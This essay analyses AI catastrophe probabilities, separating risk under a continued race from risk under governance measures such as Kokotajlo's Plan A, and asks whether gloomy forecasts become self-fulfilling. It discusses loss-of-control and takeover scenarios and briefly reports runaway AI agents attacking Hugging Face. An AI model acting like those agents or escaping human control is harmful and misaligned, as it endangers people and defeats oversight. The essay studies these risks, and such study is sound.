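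A critic could fairly ask what the plan is for. If understanding the trap is supposed to help people get out of it, it sounds odd to add that they probably won't. This might be a contradiction, or a gloomy but consistent view. We can't tell which from the 70 per cent figure, because people can arrive at it in very different ways.

### Four probabilities

Kokotajlo's figure is a headline probability, a single all-things-considered estimate of the chance of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". Such figures vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 from Musk, 10 to 25 from Amodei and 10 to 20 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that anybody giving such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

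People also use these numbers to answer different questions. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* charts many of them, with a warning that they differ in what counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Even Kokotajlo's 70 per cent is given as the chance of AI "going horribly wrong" in the interview's title and as the chance of human extinction in the description below it. AI could go horribly wrong without causing human extinction.

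For the charge of fatalism, the conditions matter most. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the race continues, and s the chance of catastrophe if somebody pulls the levers, for instance by setting up inspections that work. These are action-conditional probabilities, each supposing that people take a stated course. Let L be the chance that somebody does pull the levers. The headline probability is then

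L × s + (1 − L) × r

Here are three imaginary people who all put it at 66 per cent.

| | Chance that somebody pulls the levers (L) | Catastrophe if they do (s) | Catastrophe if they don't (r) | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 20% | 10% | 80% | 66% |
| **Ben** | 20% | 64% | 66.5% | 66% |
| **Clare** | 1%, whatever anyone does | 10% | about 66.6% | 66% |

If a campaign raised the chance of pulling the levers from 20 to 30 per cent, Anna's total would fall by 7 points, to 59 per cent. Ben's would fall by a quarter of a point, because he thinks we are in nearly as much danger with the levers as without them. Clare thinks the levers would work very well, but she has already ruled out the campaign's success.

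Only Anna has a diagnosis that guides action. Ben has identified a factor that contributes very little to the danger. Clare may be right about the cause and still be unable to use that knowledge. Biochemists showed in 1949 that an abnormal haemoglobin molecule causes sickle-cell disease, but doctors could do nothing about the molecule for decades.

An effort is worth the lever's effect multiplied by how much the effort raises L, the chance that somebody pulls the lever. The lever's effect is r − s, which is 70 points for Anna and 2.5 for Ben. The starting level of L doesn't affect the result. If Clare dropped her "whatever anyone does" and decided that a campaign could raise L from 1 to 11 per cent, the campaign would be worth 5.7 points to her, not far short of Anna's 7, though she would still expect it to fail. Clare is a fatalist about the race because she thinks L can't change, and she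 would still be one if she thought it was fixed at 20 per cent.

A rising headline probability can therefore be a reason to try harder or to give up. If Anna learned that racing was deadlier than she thought and raised r to 90 per cent, her total would rise to 74, and ten extra points of L would lower it by 8 points instead of 7. If she learned instead that the levers worked badly and raised s to 50 per cent, her total would also rise to 74, but ten extra points of L would lower it by only 3.

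A low headline number doesn't mean there is little to do, either. Someone might estimate the risk at 20 per cent because she thinks the levers will probably work (s is 10 per cent) and somebody will probably pull them (L is 80 per cent), even though she puts the risk from an unchecked race at 60 per cent. Raising L by ten points would lower her estimate by 5 points, twenty times as much as it would lower Ben's.

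To estimate the effect of a lever such as a treaty, Anna needs the chance of catastrophe supposing that somebody brings one about in the world we actually have. If she looks instead at how things tend to turn out in the futures that contain a treaty, she could easily overestimate its effect. Governments might only sign one in futures where dangerous systems give plenty of early warning, and those futures would be safer even without a treaty.

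### From AI 2027 to Plan A

Kokotajlo's team has published both a forecast and a plan, so its work is useful for testing these distinctions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research in 2027. The story ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding permanent power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that at each point the team had written down its best guess about what would happen next, which makes the scenario an unusually pure example of the predictive reading.

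The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, starts from much the same race. The team announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The deal changes several of the conditions that produce the race. New AI research takes place in data centres that publish what they are doing and admit foreign inspectors, which makes cheating hard to hide. Everyone can see the methods, so companies in several countries catch up and there is less to gain by being first. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing, so that nobody can use it to race even faster. The team suggests remote kill switches, and also that America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own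 in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, calls the plan a "wish list". He explains that in the story America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, even trying to thwart America when it benefits from doing so. He says he had been in something like despair for a year or two, and Plan A feels to him like the best hope of doing something good. Plan A retains something of the Gardener, the superintelligence that was to end the competition in *Meditations on Moloch*. The two countries hand their nuclear weapons to trustworthy AIs in about 2040, but here the rivals have to agree to it first.

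The scenario assumes that America makes good choices, in effect setting L at 100 per cent in order to work out s. In a late July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that readers should take everything in the scenario except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if somebody carried out those recommendations.

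The team's estimates of L are separate and much lower. The written summary of that interview gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. His two main fears are that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the early years, and that the deal will break down. He thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions.

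A week later Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, said that Kokotajlo had revised two of his figures after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Frazier said that Plan A had risen from 15 to 18 per cent and that Plan D, in which the companies race on as fast as they can, had dropped from 30 to 20, and Kokotajlo didn't correct him.

These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because extinction, total catastrophe and loss of control are different outcomes. If we treat them as one outcome, a total of 70 per cent with L at 18 and s at 15 implies that r is about 82. Kokotajlo's position is then much like Anna's. Raising Plan A's chances by ten points would cut his total by nearly 7 points.

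That r covers everything other than Plan A. Besides an all-out race, this includes a delay of a few months that uses up part of America's lead (Plan C), a similar delay combined with efforts to hold China back, possibly by sabotage (Plan B), and a complete shutdown (Plan S). By Frazier's figures, the chance of something other than A or D rose from 55 to 62 per cent after the attack. How good that news was depends heavily on whether the extra 7 points went mostly to sabotage or to a shutdown.

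Some of this would not show up in the headline number. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governance now looks better than he expected a year or two ago, and that alignment, the problem of getting AIs to share our goals, looks a bit worse. If L rose from 15 to 18 per cent and r rose from just under 80 to 82, his total would stay at 70, and anyone who followed only the total would miss both changes.

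Most of Plan A's value depends on the gap between r and s. Some of the team's evidence for that gap comes from about a hundred role-playing games so far, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Most games begin a few months before the companies automate AI research, and these usually end with AIs that could easily take over if they wanted to. About ten began with the United States and China having already agreed informally on something like Plan A. Those went much better on average, though some failed badly. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without looking at what the companies did with it, so there was little progress on alignment, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions.

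This is rather weak evidence, since the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned. The games are probably a better guide to what the players find plausible than to what would happen. We can't learn anything about L from them, because the organisers assumed the agreement at the start.

Kokotajlo can sound like Clare on whether anyone can move L. He told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China, a significant slowing of the companies and full transparency about research all seem unlikely. Those make up most of Plan A, and he expects whatever happens in practice to be worse than the plan. All things considered, he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

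But he also says that nobody really knows what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI progress, least of all people in Washington, who only have a sense of what is possible today. He has also changed his mind about the best route. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the deal with China, but he now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because that is more achievable and because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. He wants engineers to start building monitoring devices now, which he thinks would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Someone who thought L was fixed would have no reason to care about the order of these steps.

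He doesn't estimate how much any of these steps would raise it, though. The only revision we have figures for, from 15 to 18 per cent, followed an attack by runaway AIs rather than anything campaigners did.

Alexander suggests how effort and accident could work together. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a suitable crisis, and that governments facing one would agree a good deal 10 per cent of the time if nobody had prepared it and 40 per cent of the time if somebody had. Preparation then raises L from 5 per cent to 20. The people who did the work couldn't cause the crisis and would still be right to expect failure, but on Anna's figures they would have cut the risk by more than 10 points. These percentages are made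 up, and the true effect of having a plan ready might be far smaller, but Clare doesn't have this kind of account of L.

### Yudkowsky's bits of dignity

Yudkowsky has said much bleaker things than Kokotajlo. In "Death with Dignity", which he posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity to die with slightly more dignity. (He played along when an imaginary questioner asked if this was an April Fool's joke, without clearly taking any of it back.)

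Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, which makes his position less fatalistic than it sounds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Raising the chance of survival from 50 per cent (1 to 1) to 67 per cent (2 to 1) adds one bit, and so does raising it from 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent.

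On this scale, contributions that each multiply the odds can be added together. If the chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 999. After ten doublings they are 1,024 to 999, which is slightly better than even. The first doubling adds only a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth adds nearly 17, so people who counted percentage points might well quit after the first. Yudkowsky agreed that if enough people contributed enough bits, humanity wouldn't die, though he told readers not to get their hopes up. He also called it ridiculous to think that dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, because giving up wouldn't improve the log-odds.

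So the post isn't fatalistic in the strict sense, because Yudkowsky thought people's actions would change the odds. But log-odds measure progress better than they measure its value. One bit of progress, which doubles the odds, raises the chance that we all survive by 17 points if that chance starts at 50 per cent, but by only a tenth of a point if it starts at 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky seems to have felt this difference. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50 per cent, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

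The same difficulty affects L. The same effort may raise L less when it starts low, though a low L doesn't directly reduce the value of effort. If a campaign doubles the odds that somebody pulls the levers, Anna's L goes from 20 to 33 per cent and her total falls by 9 points. If Clare thinks L can move but starts it at 1 per cent, the same campaign lowers her total by only about half a point. With eight billion people at risk, half a point is still about 40 million lives on average. But sums like that can make almost any long shot look worthwhile, and it's reasonable to be suspicious of them.

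By 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to restrict AI development. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, makes a conditional claim about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely confident of that claim. Their treaty would put advanced computing chips under monitoring and limit how many anyone could hold outside it, perhaps to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. It would also ban research into more efficient methods, and its members would enforce it against countries that refused, using force as a last resort. As a reason for hope, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people once expected nuclear war, and it hasn't happened.

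Their confidence that r is high makes a treaty more valuable, if it would work. A treaty that brought the risk down to 25 per cent would cut it by 70 percentage points if r is 95 per cent, but by only 5 if r is 30 per cent. The book doesn't give a figure for s or L, and Yudkowsky objects to quoting a p(doom) at all.

Kokotajlo's main worry about a complete shutdown is that it wouldn't last and the race would then resume at full speed. He says he might prefer a shutdown to Plan A if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how well each approach would work and how long people could sustain it. Comparing their headline numbers, if Yudkowsky gave one, wouldn't show this.

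A commenter in a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan was gloomier than Kokotajlo and put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 per cent if the labs carry on roughly as they have. The commenter thought that regulating the research while letting it continue, as Plan A would, would reduce the danger very little, and that restricting the publication of new discoveries would work better. The commenter also wanted to put most of the available effort into planning for unlikely futures in which the political will suddenly appears.

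That is a sensible way to treat a small L if there is a plan for those futures. But the commenter also valued delay because it gave time for "some miracle", and when pressed for an example guessed at a rescue by space aliens. People can't work towards a miracle that nobody can describe. In 2022 Yudkowsky had also warned people not to act as if a comforting but improbable assumption were true, because they seldom stop at one and soon end up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one.

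### When the levers are out of reach

An engineer can report that a bridge will fall unless the council replaces its bolts, and still expect the council not to pay for them. Her pessimism about the council doesn't contradict her diagnosis of the bridge, and the more certain she is that the bridge will fall without new bolts, the more reason she has to keep pressing the council. Kokotajlo's position seems similar, judging from what he has said.

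But suppose she adds that no council could ever pay, whatever anyone said to it. Her report about the bolts might still be correct, but she could no longer call it useful advice. Similarly, an author may reach a high number by arguing that everyone who could set up inspections or fines is caught in the trap too, and that nothing will change this. That author is in Clare's position and has conceded the critics' objection. She can't answer the charge of fatalism by pointing to inspections and fines, because she has argued that nobody can set them up.

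Clare still has something to do. If safety researchers could lower r by 5 points with techniques that the racing companies would adopt, her total would fall by almost 5. Anna's would fall by 4, since she is less sure that the race will continue. So although Clare is a fatalist about the race, she needn't be one about extinction. Her position is respectable, and many people who work on safety inside AI companies may hold something like it. But it doesn't help the diagnostic defence, which was about ending the race.

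An author with a very high headline number has to lean towards Ben's or Clare's position. The overall chance of survival can't be lower than L multiplied by the chance of survival if somebody pulls the levers. If Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent covers every possible future, the chance of survival is one in 10,000. If a lever offered a 90 per cent chance of survival, the chance of anyone pulling it could then be no more than about one in 9,000. So he would have to think either that no such lever exists or that it is practically out of reach. (He may mean the number to apply only if somebody builds superintelligence, in which case he has left L open.) With a headline number of 70 per cent, the chance of someone pulling the same lever could be as high as one in three.

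Who has the power to act also matters. Most people can't sign a treaty with China, but an American president can. Kokotajlo's 18 per cent is largely a forecast of what a few such people will do, and it would be strange for a president to consult it before deciding what to do. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, which means, roughly, that a probability for your own choice doesn't help you while you are still making it. An executive who says there is no chance of an agreement that needs her company's signature is partly announcing a decision.

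For the rest of us, L depends mostly on other people, so our reasons to act depend on how much we can influence them. A senator, an engineer who can build monitoring devices and a voter in a safe seat could agree on all four probabilities and still have very different reasons to act.

### Questions for an author

A reader who meets a frightening number can first look for the condition attached to it. Phrases like "by default" or "on the current path" usually mean that the author is talking about r. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, finds a high likelihood of catastrophe on "the default trajectory" and then lists questions whose answers might help people leave it. A reader who took that likelihood as an overall probability would think the outlook was worse than the paper claims.

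A reader can next ask what the number would become if somebody pulled the author's favourite lever. If it would hardly change, the author has Ben's problem, however good the explanation of the race is. The reader can also ask whether the author's estimate of L has ever changed, and why. An estimate that stays at 1 per cent through a major accident, a new government and a change in public opinion probably has "whatever anyone does" written into it.

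| | If the race continues | If somebody pulls the levers | Chance that somebody does | How far effort could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo, July and August 2026** | Loss of control more likely than not | Roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A | 5–20%, then 18% | No figure |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025** | Everyone dies if anyone succeeds | Much better, but no figure | No figure | No figure |
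| **The forum commenter, 2026** | 98% chance of extinction or loss of control | Not much better under Plan A | Low, but no figure | No figure |

None of them has filled in the last column, which separates Anna from Clare. It's also the hardest to fill in, and any answer would be rough. A narrower question might be easier to answer. Kokotajlo would like to limit the share of their computing power that companies may use for research, for example to 20 per cent, with the rest going to customers. How much more likely would Plan A become if Congress passed that limit next year? An author who answered "three percentage points" might be badly wrong, but critics could dispute the estimate. An author who answered "not at all" for this and every other proposed step would be agreeing with the critics.

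## Do forecasts of failure make failure more likely?

The executives, ministers and voters involved in the AI race can read forecasts that nobody is likely to stop, and some of them may act on what they read. If Kokotajlo publishes an estimate that Plan A has an 18 per cent chance, doing so might raise or lower that chance.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named one of these effects in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He added that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right from the start. In another of his examples, which resembles an arms race, two nations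 become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's preparations with its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring on the war.

Merton had described the opposite effect in 1936. Marx predicted that under capitalism wealth would gather in ever fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process Marx had predicted.

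In hindsight, a self-fulfilling forecast looks just like one that would have come true anyway, and a self-defeating forecast looks like one that was wrong. To conclude that a gloomy forecast helped cause a bad outcome, we therefore need a reason beyond the fact that the outcome followed it.

### What a forecast changes in a stag hunt

In the earlier case, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, and there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. If a safe win is worth 1 and losing to the rival is worth −1, the average payoffs are as follows.

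| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2.6, B gets −1 |
| **A builds** | A gets −1, B gets −2.6 | A gets −1.8, B gets −1.8 |

This is the stag hunt in which A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. If A puts that chance at 60 per cent, pausing is worth −1.04 on average and building −1.32, so A pauses. At 30 per cent, pausing is worth −1.82 and building −1.56, so A builds.

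Suppose a respected forecaster announces that each developer has a 30 per cent chance of pausing, and both believe it. Both then build, so her forecast is too optimistic, because the true chance has become zero. If she had announced 60 per cent, both would have paused and she would have been too pessimistic. The only forecasts that stay accurate once both developers believe them are 0 and 100 per cent, apart from the 44 per cent at which they are indifferent between building and pausing. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer 0 to 100 or 100 to 0, though the developers would much rather she picked 100.

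Real developers have their own information and would give a forecast only some weight. Suppose a developer gives the forecast a quarter of the weight and its own estimate the rest. If it first thought its rival had a 70 per cent chance of pausing, a forecast of 30 per cent lowers its estimate to 60, and it still pauses. If it started at 48 per cent, the same forecast lowers its estimate to 43.5, and it builds. A gloomy forecast therefore does harm by changing the decisions of developers who were already close to building.

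In a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, a forecast of failure doesn't change either player's best choice, because racing is better whatever the rival does. If the game repeats, forecasts matter, because a player who holds back now is counting on the rival to hold back later. If two governments both read that their treaty will probably collapse by spring, each has a reason to break it before then.

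Pessimism about the danger, unlike pessimism about the rival, encourages developers to pause. Suppose the forecaster also persuades both developers that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent instead of 20. Pausing is then the better choice as long as the rival is at least 26 per cent likely to pause, so her forecast that the rival is 30 per cent likely to pause no longer starts a race. A headline probability of doom combines both kinds of pessimism, despite their opposite effects.

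Worry about a rival seems to have kept one powerful reader of *AI 2027* from committing to a pause. In May 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to call a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Whether the other side will cooperate is the question a player in a stag hunt ought to ask. The interview doesn't show that *AI 2027* made him more doubtful about China, whose rivalry had worried Washington long before the scenario appeared.

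### Do people do what they expect others to do?

The claim that a forecast is harmless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma assumes that each player wants only the highest payoff for themselves. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested how many people are like that. They divided 44 undergraduates in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed earned 0.4 tokens for every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the other three gained. Each student would end with 20 tokens if all four kept everything, and 32 if all four contributed everything. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could hope to earn a reputation.

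Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used that member's table to set his or her contribution. Of the 44 students, 13 entered 0 in every row, as a selfish player should in theory, but 22 gave more when the others gave more. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and three fitted none of these patterns.

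So half the students turned a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. The money payoffs hadn't changed, but these students didn't want to take advantage of the other player. If a developer's boss feels bad enough about exploiting a rival to lower her payoff for doing so from 5 to 2, she is playing a stag hunt too, and a forecast of what the rival will do matters to her.

The table showed the students what the others had done, whereas a forecast is only someone's opinion. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, a survey of such experiments, concludes that many people cooperate if they believe that others do. Still, the Zurich results suggest that contributions can decline even without pessimistic forecasts. Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did. If everyone gives four fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions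 that begin at 10 tokens will fall to about 5 after three more rounds. A pessimist who convinced everyone at the start that the others would give only 5 or 6 tokens would make the same decline happen sooner.

The name of a game can also change how people play it. In "The Name of the Game" (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They told some students it was the Community Game and others it was the Wall Street Game. The rules were identical, but about two thirds of the first group cooperated in the opening round, compared with about one third of the second. People who knew the players had picked out likely cooperators, but their picks did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment with Israeli pilots also found a large effect of the name. A law school handout for teachers running the game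 in class, *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), adds that most Wall Street players ended up with fewer points.

Calling AI development a race might make people race, either by changing what they expect of each other, as a forecast would, or by changing what behaviour they think is proper. Tore Ellingsen and three other economists separated these explanations in 2012 by having people play the same game under two names, the Community Game and the Stock Market Game. The name affected how people played when both moved at once, but not when one moved first and the other could see the move before replying. A player who can see what the partner has done doesn't need the name to guess it, so the name had apparently been working through expectations. This is the best experimental support for the worry that forecasts of failure make failure more likely. It also suggests a remedy, since developers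 who could watch each other would have less need for predictions.

All these players were choosing over small sums. Companies have boards, shareholders and lawyers, and perhaps fewer scruples about exploiting a competitor.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a game closer to the AI race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this risk reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

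Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they expected players to be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60. They found no difference between the two, although players in the 10 per cent version, added later, played unsafe somewhat more often. The players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, after which the odds were about 2.3 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

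This is only weak evidence against a campaign that talks only about danger. Domingos and Han found the link with the rival's moves while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating it as cause and effect. The link is weaker, and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The players were also reacting to moves they had seen, and nobody gave them a prediction of the next one.

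*Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up with language models, comes a little nearer to testing the effect of predictions. Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for the human players. The models were far more suggestible than the people. When the researchers described a company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very averse to it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also described an executive who believes that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and another who believes that firms gain only at each other's expense. Comparing play under those two descriptions would be close to the experiment this question needs, but the paper gives no results for it. The models also may not have understood the game well. A small model that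 the team examined closely could recite the rules, but it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

### Gloomy messages and effort

Most people will never decide whether to build a superintelligence. Any effect that forecasts of failure have on them is on whether they vote, write to a legislator or donate to a campaign. The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven short interventions that experts had proposed. The data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, reports 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023.

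One of the eleven interventions presented only frightening facts about what climate change will do. It made people about 12 per cent more willing to share climate information on social media, the biggest effect of any intervention on sharing. The researchers also gave everyone a tedious number-checking task in which each completed page paid for a real tree. No intervention increased the number of trees people planted, and several reduced it. Even the best interventions had effects of under 3 per cent on belief in climate change and support for climate policy.

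People readily shared the gloomy message, but it didn't lead them to plant more trees. The hopeful messages did no better, so this result doesn't confirm the charge that gloomy messages make people give up. One of the eleven messages described collective efforts that had succeeded, such as the repair of the ozone layer, and it didn't increase planting either. Perhaps a few minutes of reading seldom persuade anybody to do a boring task. Also, the gloomy message described how bad the damage would be. It didn't predict that everyone else would fail to act, which is the forecast that matters in a trap.

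Experiments on AI risk also leave open whether warnings make people feel less able to act. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Those headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. This counters the criticism that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it doesn't show whether the worried readers felt able to do anything. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a "doomsday packet" of articles, including one about Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, with quiz questions on each. Its title question is about how people see AI, not whether they think they can influence it.

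Researchers could run a better test at little cost. Everyone would read the same explanation of why AI companies race and what inspections would change, and half would also read that experts think inspections will probably never happen. Each reader would then get a few pounds to keep or give to a campaign for inspections. If those who read the forecast gave less, that would be some direct evidence for the charge that fatalism discourages action, which for now rests mainly on reports like Grace's of friends who thought the effort futile.

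### Did talk of a race help to start one?

The most serious version of the charge concerns governments. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the language of racing dangerous, as well as the race itself. They worried that such language would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they also thought that some of this language reflected existing competition. Companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

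ÓhÉigeartaigh has since gone further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, whose title refers to the supposed race between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that makes the same accusation. According to the passage, the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China describes its own AI development. It also claims that many of those who spread the story stand to gain from it, through their investments or through lighter regulation, and that the race that does exist is mostly between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* likewise denies that a race to AGI is under way, but notes that some people seem to believe it has started. If that is right, their belief meets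 the first part of Merton's definition, because it begins as a mistake.

The belief must also change what people do. There is good evidence that American officials hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who found that their private conversations about AI with President Biden's senior officials always came back to China. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* describes them as reportedly influential in American policy circles. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports.

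The dates fit a self-fulfilling forecast, but they also fit several other explanations. The commission exists to watch China, so it probably would have worried about China without the essay. Stronger evidence of the essay's influence would be drafts that changed after members read it, or members who said it had changed their minds. China offers a rough comparison. If the story of a race is weaker there and Beijing is also less intent on racing, that would be consistent with talk causing racing. But a shortage of advanced chips could also explain both, since it would give China less reason to race or to boast about it.

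*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) applies Merton's phrase to the military, describing a "self-fulfilling prophecy of inevitable AI-driven militarism". Marijn Hoijtink's essay in the collection describes how Western armed forces, under pressure from what she calls a highly rhetorical technology race, have set up new offices to get around their own slow procedures. The offices exist, but it is harder to say whether the rhetoric produced them, since armies have long complained about slow procurement.

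During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, when it was in fact ahead. After he won, his administration built up the American missile force very quickly. The false belief may have helped to start the build-up, as with Merton's two nations, but other pressures kept it going. Kennedy's officials learned early in 1961 that the Soviet lead was imaginary, and they still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

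In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames a different forecast, the warning that AGI was nearly here. In his view, people who used this warning to try to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

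Marcus offers no measurements, but the payoff table shows how a warning could have this effect. Suppose that officials hear a warning about superintelligence and remember only the part about power. They now think that winning is worth 3 instead of 1, and that losing is worth −3, while the danger stays the same. Building while China pauses used to be worth −1 to them and is now worth 0.6, so they would build even if they were sure that China would pause. The warning has turned their stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even if they heard nothing pessimistic about the chances of cooperation.

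Marcus could also have cited Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so the ranking needn't be taken too seriously. But he helped found OpenAI, so his account of why it was started is better evidence than a coincidence of dates.

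However, this evidence concerns warnings that AI would be powerful and dangerous, at a time when few people had heard them. By the mid-2020s, hundreds of millions of people used the companies' products, and investors had plenty of other reasons to pay attention. If the systems really are as important as people warned, governments would have noticed eventually, and the warnings would have brought the race forward by some years. That would still be a serious harm if safety research needed those years, but less serious than causing the race.

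Readers can also mistake a prediction for a recommendation. *Against racing to AGI* mentions *AI 2027* while listing people who favour racing, but explains that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one. A busy official who has heard only that a former OpenAI researcher expects a race with China may miss this distinction.

### Kennedy's other warning

The favourite example of people who think gloomy forecasts can prevent what they predict also comes from Kennedy. On 21 March 1963 he told a press conference that unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear weapon,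 though Israel had probably built some without announcing it. There are nine nuclear powers today.

If Kennedy's warning helped to bring about those treaties, and the treaties held the number down, then his forecast was self-defeating in a useful way. But it may just have been too high. Many countries that could have built a bomb found that it would be expensive and make their neighbours nervous. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan gave them less need for bombs of their own, and in the 1970s American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The Cuban missile crisis, five months before the press conference, had frightened people more than any forecast could. The treaties and the low number might have come about without Kennedy's warning, and we have no way to test that.

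The effect of a warning can sometimes be judged by comparing countries that responded to it differently. Before 2000, experts warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the new year began. Some countries spent heavily on repairs and others, such as Italy, spent much less, yet few countries in either group had serious trouble. That makes it harder for the heavy spenders to claim that the warnings saved them, at least from the worst outcomes predicted. The spread of nuclear weapons offers no such comparison, because every country heard the same warning and lived under the same treaties.

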